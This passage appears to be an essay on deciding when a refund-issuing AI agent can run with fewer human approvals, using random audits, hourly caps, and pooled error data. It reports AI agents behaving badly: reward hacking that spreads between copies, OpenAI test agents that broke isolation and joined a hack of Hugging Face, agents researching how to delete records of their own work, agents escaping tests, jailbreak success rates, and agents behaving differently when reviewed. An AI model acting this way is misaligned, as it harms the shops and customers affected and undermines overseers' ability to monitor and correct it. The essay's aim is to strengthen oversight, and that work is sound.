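If a shop runs 100 copies of one agent, a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. The copies may also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated too. When they later worked on a new problem with no cheating in view, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen cheating. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% of agents still cheated.

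In July 2026, something similar happened outside a planned experiment, while OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and 700 went on to take part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Counting those agents as 1,200 independent tests would have greatly overestimated the evidence.

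Random checks work well against a shared fault that shows up repeatedly. Suppose a price change makes every copy of the agent refund too much on one product. If staff check a random 5% of refunds soon after they are issued, they will catch the error after about 20 wrong refunds on average, and within 59 in 95% of cases. The average loss by then is about $400 if each error loses the shop $20, but $400,000 if each loses it $20,000.

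A fault that affects thousands of refunds within minutes would do its damage before any such check caught it. The shop could limit the loss with an hourly cap. It normally issues about 14 refunds an hour, so it could stop all refunds automatically at 50. At $20 each, it would then lose at most $1,000 in an hour.

The shop also has to demote every copy together. Hsu and colleagues apply this idea to banks where staff build thousands of agents on one internal platform. The platform has its own reliability claim, and if that claim fails, so do the claims of all the agents that rely on it. Vaid's results suggest that the shop should also clear the cheat from the agents' shared records before letting any of them work alone again.

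### Customers who look for a weak spot

A failure rate describes the requests customers happened to make. A fraudster will try many wordings until one works, then reuse it and perhaps sell it. The 3,000 clean refunds may include no serious attempt at fraud, since nobody had much reason to study the agent while a person had to approve each one.

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to get AI models to break their rules. In the one that ended on 27 November 2026, the most resistant model broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A refund agent may be easier or harder to fool, but repeated attempts will also raise the chance of success there.

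A longer record with honest customers does little to answer this objection, but restricting the agent does more. If the agent can refund at most $20, once per order, and only to the card that paid, a fraudster who fools it every time still gains little from each order. A single fraudulent $20,000 refund would cost the shop as much as 1,000 fraudulent $20 refunds. The shop can also hire people to attack the agent before release and send unusual requests to a human reviewer, though reviewers can be fooled too, especially if they see only the agent's summary of the conversation.

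### Behaviour under observation

A person reviewed all 3,000 refunds, and the agent may have been able to tell. If it behaves differently when it expects a review, the record doesn't show how it would behave without one.

METR's investigation gives some reason for concern, because the OpenAI agents extensively researched how to alter or delete the records of their own work. They wrongly expected the test's automatic scorer to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

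The shop can test whether the agent makes more mistakes without approval by letting a random half of its small refunds go through unapproved and continuing to require approval for the rest. Someone then audits a sample from both halves, without knowing which is which. If the unapproved half contains more mistakes, the shop should bring back approval. The audit has to be unpredictable, because an agent that behaves well only when checked would pass any audit it could recognise, just as it passed the earlier approvals.

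This comparison can detect only differences that show up fairly often. An agent that behaved well until it had an unusually valuable opportunity to misbehave would have a perfect record up to that point, and no number of properly handled $20 refunds could rule out such behavior. The best protection is to keep such opportunities out of its reach by limiting what it can spend, delete or change without a person's approval.

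### Who should hold the record and decide

A developer has the most data on its agents and the most to gain from their release. The public also depends on developers to disclose many of the worst failures. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its models escaping from tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Such disclosures are valuable, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because OpenAI doesn't publish how much its agents did without incident.

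Two collections of incidents compiled by outsiders are useful for finding out how agents fail, but they too leave out how much work the agents did in total, which is needed to decide whether to require fewer approvals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has 3,607 reports from users, 121 of which describe severe or irreversible harm. The user reports are unverified, and an AI model sorted them.

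Organisations that use agents could supply the missing figures, because they know how many refunds an agent issued, how many a person checked and how many were wrong. If they sent those counts to an independent body, along with the model version and the size of the refunds, it could calculate error rates that no single shop can. A shop with 30 large refunds and no errors has an upper bound of about 10% on its error rate. A hundred such shops would together have 3,000 refunds and a bound of 0.1%, provided they use the same version under similar rules. The FAA combines the world fleet's engine-hours for the same reason. Even 3,000 is far short of the 120,000 that $20,000 refunds require.

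Who should decide whether an agent needs fewer approvals depends on who bears the loss from its mistakes. A shop that pays for its agent's wrong refunds has good reason to judge that risk carefully, and needs nobody's permission to let the agent issue small refunds without staff approval. But customers lose money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, so the shop has much less reason to worry about those mistakes. Its random checks should include refusals, and a consumer regulator could require this.

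Where mistakes mainly harm other people, as with medicines or bank accounts, a public authority should set the threshold for loosening checks before anyone sees the results. Utah's state agency did part of this for Doctronic's prescription renewals, fixing the stages in advance but setting no minimum rate. American bank regulators, by contrast, left AI agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, as Hsu and colleagues note, so each bank largely defines reliability for itself.

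Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the bank describes its own agent. At the middle level, the bank runs standard tests, and at the highest, a qualified outside assessor runs them. Using an outside assessor is clearly better, but a bank that chooses and pays its assessor can look for a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning assessors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers or banks, so that no assessor's income depends on a favourable result.

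METR's investigation shows that outsiders can get useful access. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them broader data after they pointed out gaps. But it chose which dates they could examine, and it could have refused to let them in. An authority that decides on promotions would need a legal right to the data and the power to demote an agent if its developer withholds that data.
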